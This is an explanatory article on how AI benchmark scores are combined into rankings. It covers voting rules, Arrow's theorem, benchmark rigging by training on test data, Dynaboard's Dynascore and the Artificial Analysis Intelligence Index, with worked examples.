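*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examined how near-copies of a candidate affect elections under different voting rules. It found that Borda count broke independence conditions more often than either instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, or Ranked Pairs, which builds a ranking from the largest pairwise majorities. Leaderboards often list several versions of the same model, so the problem is probably relevant to them.

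The problem disappears if each voter is a single question that every model answers once. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that such a question can only separate right from wrong, so Borda count reduces to ranking by accuracy. This happens because tied models share the average of their positions. If $k$ of $n$ models are right, their average position is $(k+1)/2$ and the average position of the rest is $(k+n+1)/2$. The difference is $n/2$ for any $k$, so every correct answer is worth the same, and adding models can't reverse the order of two others. If each model attempts a question several times, the question can rank models more finely, and this guarantee no longer holds.

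### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists the conditions that he placed on a method of combining rankings. In terms of benchmarks they are:

- The rule works for any set of task rankings and always returns a coherent overall ranking.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
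- No single task decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more models and several tasks, no rule that works from task rankings alone can satisfy all of these. Borda count and mean win rate violate independence, as the example showed. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but doesn't always return a coherent ranking.

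Zhang and Hardt give a nine-task example of both failures. Four tasks rank three models 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so majority comparisons form a cycle with no top model. Under mean win rate, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. They then add a fourth model that doesn't change the order of the first three on any task, and model 2 leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16.

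The theorem applies to ordinal rules, which use only positions. It doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves, which Zhang and Hardt call cardinal. An average can satisfy all four conditions, but it assumes that scores on different tasks are comparable. The theorem shows that every ordinal rule fails on some possible table, but a rule may still work without difficulty on a given leaderboard's table.

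Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that Arrow's independence condition is unjustifiably strong and should be weakened. The example with C and D shows why someone might agree, since their positions gave some information about how far apart A and B were. The argument is less persuasive for a leaderboard if developers can choose what to enter.

### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

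Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often or how badly real benchmarks fail. To measure this, Zhang and Hardt compared how diverse a benchmark's tasks are with how sensitive its ranking is to changes that shouldn't matter.

Diversity is the extent to which tasks rank the models differently. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s positions over $m$ tasks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums over $n$ models. Then

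$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)} .$$

The diversity is 0 if the rankings are the same on all tasks and close to 1 if they are unrelated. For the four models above, the sums are 6, 5, 8 and 11 and the squared deviations add up to 21, so the diversity is $1 - 252/540$, or 0.53.

To measure the sensitivity of ordinal benchmarks, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the subset of the remaining 80% that would most change the order at the top. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that task by the same factor without changing their expected order. It has the same effect as giving the task less weight, like the change of scale that put A ahead of B on the mean.

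Across seven cardinal benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order. Across eleven ordinal benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst-case change moved one model by 86% of the possible distance. SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst-case change moved a model by 33%. In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the possible distance.

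Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark gains diversity only by losing stability. This is plausible at the extremes, because a benchmark that repeats one task is perfectly stable and one made of random tasks has no stable order. But their figures for cardinal benchmarks come from severe changes. Their search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task, and few people would call that irrelevant. Even when at least half of the answers in every task stayed intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45% of the possible distance.

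These are also worst cases found by an optimiser searching for them, and the choice of rule sometimes makes almost no difference. *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models on building interactive data dashboards, got exactly the same order from average win rates as from two statistical models of pairwise preferences. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics, and using the median instead gave a ranking that correlated at 0.974 with the original. Once the score matrix exists, recomputing a ranking under a second rule takes almost no work, so a dashboard builder can check whether the choice matters.

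### When majority voting gives a coherent ranking

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the sets that cause problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Arrow*, using HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. Within each subject, they treated metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length, rather than tasks, as the voters that rank the models.

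If the model that wins on more metrics ranks higher in each pair, the rankings can form a cycle. In formal logic, a version of GPT-4 beat a Qwen1.5 model on accuracy and length, the Qwen model beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. A search over sets of three metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Ranking by average position avoids cycles, but adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of some pair in 44 subjects.

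Cycles can't occur if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd, as the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model top and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. If the metrics are sorted from left to right by the position of their top models, the middle metric's top model beats every other model by majority. It beats any model to its left because the middle metric and all the metrics after it rank the middle metric's top model higher, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for models to its right.

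On the subject "human aging", for example, the preview version of GPT-4 did best on accuracy, the June 2023 version on length, and GPT-3.5 on time. The models fit on a line in that order, and the June version, in the middle, beat each of the others on two of the three metrics. Three models fit on a line if, and only if, at least one of them doesn't come last on any metric. The models in the formal logic cycle don't fit on a line, because each came last on one metric.

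The researchers combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. In 1,426 of the 3,486 resulting settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, so Arrow's other conditions can be met there. This number needs some qualification:

- Black's guarantee needs an odd number of metrics, which leaves 975 of the 1,426 settings.
- Metrics that measure nearly the same thing pass almost automatically. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched answers, 411 of 415 settings passed. With time or length included, 1,015 of 3,071 did.
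- The result depends on how the analysis breaks ties. With random tie-breaking, the share fell from 41% to 30%.
- Larger fields pass less often. With three metrics, rankings within a subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but 23% of the time for nine.

The conditions in *Beyond Arrow* hold mostly where metrics already agree, which is where diversity is low, so the paper doesn't overturn Zhang and Hardt's trade-off. For a buyer, its more useful finding is that a full coherent ranking is often unnecessary. *Beyond Arrow* compares seven classifiers on accuracy and two measures of speed, using 80 datasets from the OpenML repository. None of the datasets was single-peaked, but 40 gave a coherent majority ranking, and on 61 one classifier beat every other. Where no such winner exists, the paper suggests shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every classifier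 outside it, then choosing within the group by whatever matters most for the application.

### How many tasks a developer must train on

The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are honest, but a developer can raise a model's score on a task by training it on the test data. How much this improves the model's rank depends on the aggregation rule. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place.

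For the mean, the calculation is short. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the model's mean score and the leader's, and let $G_{(1)} \geq G_{(2)} \geq \dots$ be the largest possible gains on each of the $m$ tasks, sorted from largest to smallest. Training on some tasks raises the model's mean by the sum of their gains divided by $m$. The cheapest plan is to start with the largest gains, and the number of tasks needed is

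$$k_{\text{mean}} = \min\Bigl\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \geq m\Delta\Bigr\} .$$

In the four-model example, C is in third place with scores that add up to 1.83, which is 0.37 behind the leader B's 2.20. Training on task 2 alone is enough to move C into first place, because raising its score on that task from 0.58 to 1 adds 0.42.

The calculation favours the developer by assuming that training gives its model a perfect score on every task it trained on, never lowers its scores on other tasks, and affects no other model. It also assumes that rivals don't respond. In practice, leaked test data may help only partly and may make a model worse on other tasks, so real manipulation would probably take more tasks than calculated here.

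The team treated each model in turn as the one to promote, using 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model, then for the median model among the quarter with the highest mean scores.

| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
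|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 21 | 18 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate in every column. For example, suppose a model averages 0.70 across MMLU's 57 subjects, the leader averages 0.80, and the model scores only 0.50 on its weakest subjects. The model needs a total gain of 5.7 to catch the leader. Raising a weak subject to a perfect score adds 0.50, so 12 subjects are enough. Now suppose the same model beats half its 21 rivals on every subject and the leader beats 95% of them. The gap in win rate is 0.45 per subject, or about 25.7 in total. Reaching first place on a subject closes about 0.55 of that, including the one win that the leader loses, so the developer needs 47 subjects. Win rate requires more subjects because first place is only slightly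 above the leader's usual position, while a perfect score is far above the leader's average.

The median and pairwise majority can hide poor results on almost half of the tasks. A model with perfect scores on 29 of 57 subjects has a perfect median and beats or ties every rival on a majority of subjects, whatever it scores on the other 28.

The models in the top quarter matter most, because a developer whose model is far behind has little reason to try to reach first place. For these top models, the advantage of win rate over the mean is smaller in absolute terms but still large. On MMLU, they would need to train on 21 subjects to rank first under win rate, against 6.5 under the mean. Three of the 22 models could rank first on MMLU under the mean with five subjects or fewer, while under win rate only the existing leader could, and it needs no training. These MMLU counts are rough because there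 are so few models.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks under Borda count or mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because their whole analysis, which solved the problem for thousands of models, took about two hours on a laptop.

### Resistance to training against dependence on entrants

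These figures, which seem to favour mean win rate, assume a fixed list of rivals. A developer who can add models can manipulate a win rate more easily. In the example with C and D, B took first place from A without any training on test data, and adding two weaker copies of B would have been enough. Adding models does not change the mean scores of the others, although training on test data can easily inflate a mean.

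Which weakness matters more depends on who decides which models are included. HELM's staff chose which models to run, so a developer couldn't flood the leaderboard with variants, and win rate's resistance to training was an advantage. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the 4,507 models came from only 718 accounts, an average of about six each. Win rate is riskier there unless the maintainers count only one model per developer when calculating it. They could still list every model.

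Under pairwise majority, other entrants can't change the result between two models. On MMLU's top quarter, this method was almost as hard to manipulate by training as win rate, but it was much easier to manipulate on BIG-Bench Hard. It can also produce cycles, although each suite had one model that beat all the others.

Unlike the maintainer of a public leaderboard, a buyer choosing between A and B can ignore C and D and compare A and B on each of the three tasks. The choice then depends on whether B's lead of 0.20 on task 3 matters more than A's leads of 0.02 on the other two, and that depends on how often the buyer's users will need each task.

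## Dynaboard: trading accuracy against robustness, fairness and speed

A model's accuracy, memory use (in gigabytes) and speed (in examples per second) have different units, so combining them into one score requires an exchange rate, such as how much extra memory one more point of accuracy is worth. Different buyers want different rates. Dynaboard, a leaderboard for language models that Facebook (now Meta) released in May 2021, combined five metrics into one number, the Dynascore. It estimated default exchange rates from the models it was ranking and let users change the weights.

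### Costs that leaderboards leave out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) sets out the argument behind Dynaboard. In economics, a product's utility is the benefit a consumer gets from it. The paper treats a leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compares it with the people who use the models.

Suppose a simple baseline scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. Many users might want a small model that scores 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build one because it wouldn't come first. Ranking by accuracy also ignores the computing resources needed to make predictions, so the top model can be too large or slow for most people to use. A model also gains no places for being more robust or fairer.

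Because utility differs from user to user, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked leaderboards to publish figures such as model size, speed and energy use, instead of looking for a better universal ranking. They also suggested an interface where users could weight each metric and filter out models that didn't meet their criteria. Ethayarajh then worked with Facebook's researchers to build such an interface.

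### How the Dynascore works

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where developers uploaded models instead of reporting their own scores. The platform ran every model on the same data and hardware and measured accuracy (or a similar score, such as F1), throughput in examples per second, memory, fairness and robustness. The fairness score was the share of predictions that stayed the same when a program swapped gendered words, or names associated with different ethnic groups. The robustness score was calculated the same way, but with typing errors and paraphrases.

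The calculation first converts every metric so that higher is better. For example, memory used becomes memory saved, which is the memory limit minus the amount used.

The next step estimates the exchange rates. In economics, the marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for one more unit of another while remaining equally satisfied. Dynaboard had no data on what users would give up, so it used the differences between models. Sort the $n$ models from most to least accurate and call them $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For a metric $M$, the average rate is

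$$\text{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{acc}(x_i)-\text{acc}(x_{i+1})}\right| .$$

Each term is the change in $M$ per point of accuracy between two neighbours in the accuracy ranking. The term measures a real trade-off when the more accurate model is slower, but because it uses the absolute value, it also counts a difference as a trade-off when the more accurate model is faster. Ma and colleagues defend this as a rough estimate that lets every model contribute to the average.

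Dividing a metric by its rate converts it into points of accuracy. If the average rate is 0.5 GB per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The Dynascore is then a weighted sum,

$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_{M} w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M)} ,$$

in which accuracy has a rate of 1. By default, accuracy receives half the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally, because equal weights for all the metrics could favour a tiny, fast model that is nearly always wrong. With five metrics, accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. A model that loses one point of accuracy must therefore gain four times the average rate on another metric to make up for it.

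Ma and colleagues rejected a more common method of measuring each score in standard deviations from the mean. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, that method ranked Google's T5, with an F1 score of 67, below a baseline that always gave the same answer and scored 32. T5's unusually high memory use outweighed its advantage in F1.

### An example with three models

Suppose a leaderboard compares three invented models on accuracy and throughput.

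| Model | Accuracy (points) | Examples per second | Throughput in accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Y | 86 | 22 | 11 |
| Z | 76 | 32 | 16 |

Between X and Y, throughput changes by 12 and accuracy by 4, a rate of 3 examples per second per point. Between Y and Z, both change by 10, a rate of 1. The average rate is 2, and dividing throughput by 2 gives the last column.

| Weight on accuracy | X | Y | Z | Winner |
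|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 64.0 | X |
| 0.5 (default) | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.0 | Y |
| 0.3 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.0 | Z |

Each weighting puts a different model first. Let $w$ be the weight on accuracy. X leads Y by 4 points in accuracy and trails it by 6 in converted throughput, so X beats Y when $4w > 6(1-w)$, or $w > 0.6$. By the same method, Z beats Y when $w$ is below 1/3. A buyer therefore only needs to know which of the three ranges their weight falls in.

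### The published rankings and what became of the platform

Microsoft's DeBERTa came first under the default weights on all four of Dynaboard's original tasks: inference between sentences, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. It also had the highest F1 score on each, so the extra metrics didn't change the winner, but they did lower T5's ranking, since it was slow and used a lot of memory.

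Near the bottom of the sentiment ranking, a baseline that always chose the most common label had a Dynascore of 57.9, above the 57.4 of FastText, a small, fast older model. The baseline ranked higher even though its F1 score was 35.9 and FastText's was 53.3. It scored 100 on both fairness and robustness because its answer never changed when names or spellings did.

Dynaboard was part of Dynabench, Facebook's platform for collecting difficult test data. Facebook AI (2021) soon let outside researchers set up their own tasks there. The platform later moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, according to the old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and reported more than 1,800 registered users, then merged the group with DataPerf, a project on data quality. The plans in MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* include new Dynabench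 tasks and better support for experiments with large language models, but not the Dynascore.

### Exchange rates depend on which models are present

Removing a model from the leaderboard can change the rates and therefore the order of the remaining models. Without Z in the example above, the only remaining rate is the one between X and Y, which is 3. X then ranks first whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.5, instead of above 0.6. A user who gives accuracy a weight of 0.55 would see the recommendation switch from Y to X, although neither model had changed.

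The published sentiment scores show a much larger effect. Ma and colleagues demonstrated custom weights by splitting the weight equally between accuracy, throughput and memory. DeBERTa stayed first with 31.1, and FastText rose from last to third with 30.5. Repeating the calculation without T5 puts FastText first with 48.4. The baseline that always gives the same answer comes second with 44.1, and DeBERTa falls to fifth of the six models with 42.4. (The paper gives the memory limit as 16 GB, but its scores fit 32 GB, which these figures use. The limit doesn't affect the order.)

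T5 had this much influence because it scored only 0.54 F1 points below Facebook's RoBERTa while using 4.92 GB more memory, a rate of 9.1 GB per point. That pair accounted for 63% of the total used to calculate the average of 2.4 GB per point. Without T5, the average falls to 0.7 GB, so each gigabyte saved counts for more than three times as much.

A difference of half a point may be noise, and the formula gives the most influence to pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. Ma and colleagues skipped pairs only if their accuracies differed by less than 0.0001. They acknowledged that a higher threshold would be reasonable, because many test sets are too small for even a difference of 0.1 to be significant. Under the default weights, DeBERTa stays first when T5 is removed, so the problem is most serious for people who use Dynaboard's custom weights to give speed and memory more weight.

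### Observed trade-offs and users' preferences

Even a stable rate would describe the available models, not what a buyer wants. If those models use an extra 2.4 GB of memory for each additional point of accuracy, a company with spare memory might accept an extra 10 GB per point, while a maker of small devices might accept none. Ma and colleagues describe their rate as the one at which model creators, as a group, trade a metric for accuracy.

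Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed more direct ways to learn users' preferences. One was to ask them how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Another was to infer preferences from the models people choose, though developers rarely publish usage figures and users may choose without knowing all the facts.

*Dynaboard* (2021), Facebook AI's post announcing the platform, answers this objection by stating that there is no single correct way to rank models and that users can adjust the weights. The paper calls the default rates a starting point.

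This is a good answer as far as it goes. A user with weights $w_{\text{acc}}$ and $w_M$ is willing to give up one point of accuracy for

$$\frac{w_{\text{acc}}}{w_M}\,\text{AMRS}(M)$$

units of $M$, so some choice of weights will produce any rate the user wants. But the user has to know the current average rate to find those weights, and has to find new ones whenever it changes. With equal weights on sentiment, one point was worth 2.4 GB with T5 on the leaderboard and 0.7 GB without it. A simpler design would let users enter their own rate, such as 2 GB per point, which other models couldn't affect.

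Newer tools can have the same weakness. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing models in high-stakes fields, rescales each metric using the candidates' highest and lowest scores before applying the weights. A new candidate with an extreme score therefore changes how much a given difference on that metric counts, even if the weights stay the same. The framework also lets teams set hard limits on cost and response time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can favour a model that is worse on a critical metric, and minimum requirements like these guard against that.

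### How much the exact weights matter

In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) used the Dynascore to rank search systems under many different weights for accuracy, cost and response time. On the search benchmark MS MARCO, the small or medium setting of ColBERTv2 generally ranked first when accuracy mattered most. A cheaper system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally ranked first when cost and speed mattered much more. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, ranked first only when accuracy had almost no weight.

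A buyer with a rough idea of its priorities could have used these results without choosing exact weights. However, the winner also depended on the test data. ColBERTv2's large setting never won on MS MARCO but won most often on XOR-TyDi, a multilingual test that none of the systems had been trained on.

Weights can matter more when the columns measure different risks. *aiXamine* (2026) ranked 15 models on nine tests of safety, security and related properties, using six sets of weights for uses such as healthcare and coding. Four models came first under at least one set. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing models, varies the user's weights by 20% and reports whether the top recommendation is sensitive to the change. In the three-model example, this would move the accuracy weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Y stays first until the weight reaches 0.6, where X ties with it.

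Buyers can also narrow the choice of models before choosing weights. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) first removes every model that another Pareto-dominates. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses no weights and reports the models that no rival beats on every objective. Three models qualified on coding, mathematics and instruction following, so a buyer would still have to choose among them.

### Combining HELM's metrics by rank

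Rankings can combine metrics without exchange rates. *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Harman and Scheuerman, describes a method that looks for a model that beats every other on a majority of metrics. If there is none, the method uses Borda count, which gives each model points for its position on each metric. The paper demonstrates Borda count on 67 models from HELM, ranked in eight categories that comprise HELM's seven metrics and summarisation.

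Cohere's Command beta, with 52.4 billion parameters, came first with 457 points. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion, had the best results in accuracy, fairness and robustness but came seventh with 385. HELM had no scores for Llama 2 on calibration, efficiency or summarisation, and the method ranked it low in those categories instead of leaving them out. Counting only the other five categories, Llama 2 comes second with 297 points to Command beta's 304, so its seventh place mostly reflects the missing scores.

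Treating the eight categories equally is also a choice of weights. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in the original HELM results, so an accurate model gets credit three times for much the same ability.

Harman and Scheuerman then repeated the analysis with 25 smaller models, and some pairs changed order. Vicuna 13B had ranked below Mistral 7B in the full table but came second among the small models. They consider this an advantage, because the method penalises a model less for gaps that similar models share. But the order changed because a model's rank under Borda count depends on which other models are included, as it also does under the Dynascore.

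### Letting users weight the questions

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets users weight types of question instead of metrics. It analyses 135,634 comparisons from LMArena, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Each category is scored by the share of votes a model wins, so the scores can be combined without converting between units. A buyer can also base the weights on something observable, such as how often its users ask each type of question.

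About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI, so the overall ranking gave heavy weight to programmers' interests. Rankings within some categories had correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

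Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users select categories, weight them and read example prompts, and tested it with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered for their work. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it was based on too few votes. The study does not show whether the interface helped people choose better models.

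The researchers warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. Weights also cannot correct a column that measures the wrong thing. On mathematics prompts where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A tutoring company that gave mathematics more weight would therefore partly reward models for persuasive wrong answers. It would do better to replace the votes in that category with a test of correctness.

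## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a fixed-weight score for choosing a model

The testing company Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index itself, whereas Dynaboard let users choose the weights on its metrics. The index gives each model a single score, so buyers can compare models at a glance, but they have to accept the company's judgement of which skills matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index on October 27, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on 57.

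### Nine tests in four areas

Version 5 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four areas, and each area counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis lists the size of each test in its methodology.

| Area | Test | Weight | Tasks | Private | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | 91 | yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 657 | yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
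| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | no | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 15% | 132 | yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | no | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | no | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | yes | GPT-6 Astra |
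| General | AA-Omniscience (facts) | 15% | 3,000 | yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | no | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The private tests, whose questions or answers are not public, make up 60% of the index. This makes them hard for developers to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Developers could still inflate a model's score by training on the public tests. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model in third place with 55 points, scored 58% on Terminal-Bench-Science. In the worst case, training on that test's public tasks could raise the score to 100%, adding 6.3 points to Sol's index score and putting it first.

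AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, so Artificial Analysis converts them before including them in the average. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's leading rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%. The divisor works like a second weight, since halving it to 1,000 would make every difference between models on this test count twice as much. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't change existing scores, whereas they could under the Dynascore or mean win rate.

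### How far a change of weights moves a model

Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. These four area scores average 26.05, and the model's published index is 26.0. Raschka warns that the average and the published index won't always match, because a model's public Briefcase rating can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the rating it uses in the index.

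An index of 26 greatly understates how useful this model would be to a buyer who wants help with business documents and never does science. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work would raise its index by $0.10 \times (40.6 - 13.0)$, or 2.8 points.

For two models, the effect depends on the differences between them. Let $d_k$ be the first model's lead over the second on test $k$. Moving a share of weight $\delta$ from test $j$ to test $k$ changes the overall lead by

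$$\delta\,(d_k - d_j) .$$

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode (46% against 42%) and trails it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% against 63%). Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase a one-point overall lead, but it would also almost remove FrontierCode from the index. On the other two tests with published scores for both models, Opus leads by 4 points on HLE-Diamond and trails by 11 on CritPt, so moving about 7 percentage points of weight from HLE-Diamond to CritPt would produce a tie. The 7-point figure is approximate because Astra's CritPt score came from a lower effort setting than its index score. The overall lead is also uncertain, since scores that round to 58 and 57 could be almost equal or nearly two points apart.

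Tests with the same weight can have different effects on the ranking. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 32 on the index, 26 points behind Opus. FrontierCode, where it scored 28%, accounts for 2.7 of those points, while Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 13%, accounts for 6.9.

Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind Opus overall but scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi is therefore worth including in a trial if a buyer needs a model for command-line work.

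### The margin of error and later standings

Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.2, based on more than ten repeats of the tests with certain models. The interval covers variation between runs on the same questions, but not how much scores would change with new questions.

The standard error formula for accuracy gives an idea of how large that change could be. For Opus 5.5, it gives at most 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 7.7 on CritPt and 4.3 on FrontierCode. Averaging several attempts per task makes the true errors somewhat smaller. After weighting, the three errors are 0.88, 0.77 and 0.65 index points, and combining them gives

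$$\sqrt{0.88^2 + 0.77^2 + 0.65^2} \approx 1.3 .$$

The other six tests add a little more error. The error on a paired difference between two models is usually about the same size. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that Opus would do better than Astra on new tasks, while a 12-point lead is very unlikely to be noise.

The order at the top soon changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first at its highest effort setting. Later that month, Artificial Analysis reported in a headline that OpenAI was in second place after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

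### Cost and effort settings

The index does not include price, which Artificial Analysis reports separately as the average cost of one index task. An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort setting | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

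GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of the leader at about an eighth of the cost. If three index points meant three more successes in every 100 tasks, a buyer who chose Opus over Sol would pay about $290 for each extra success. That could be worth paying for a legal contract but far too much for sorting email. A buyer could save money by running Opus at low effort, but it would still cost nearly as much as Sol and score 20 points lower.

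The headline score may also come from a setting the buyer won't use. According to Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 57 at maximum effort and takes 19.2 minutes per task. At high effort it scores 55 and takes 8.0 minutes. At medium effort, the default, it scores 52 and takes 6.6 minutes. A company that keeps the default therefore gets a lower score than GPT-6.1 Sol achieves at maximum effort.

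The cost figures depend on the tasks as well as the model. In early September, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort. On version 5 of the index, it cost $13.04 at the same setting. The figures can guide buyers to cheaper models, but buyers would need to measure the actual cost on their own work. Research leaderboards for agents have the same limitation.

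### How new tests changed the gaps between models

Open-weights models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weights entry was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The version 5 entry was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that buyers could download scored 32 points, 26 fewer than Opus.

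Two tests that were new in version 5 account for more than half of the 12-point gap. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond against Opus's 68%, a difference worth 3.1 index points, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 59%, worth another 3.8. The gap may have grown because developers of open-weights models had tuned them to the older tests, which made the earlier gap too small, or because version 5 gives more weight to scientific work, where these models are weaker. The increase from 3 to 12 points fits either explanation, and it isn't evidence that open-weights models got worse or that the leaders suddenly improved.

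The scores of two closed models moved apart in the same way. On September 9, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra now has 57 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a score of 50 for that model at its best setting.

Removing easy questions can also widen the gap between models' scores. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index omits 30 that seven leading models all solved on each of five attempts. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% and Opus 61%. If both also solved all 30 omitted questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test, and the gap would fall from 11 points to 6. The harder version separates strong models better, but an 11-point gap on it doesn't mean that one model would fail 11 more of every 100 ordinary physics tasks.

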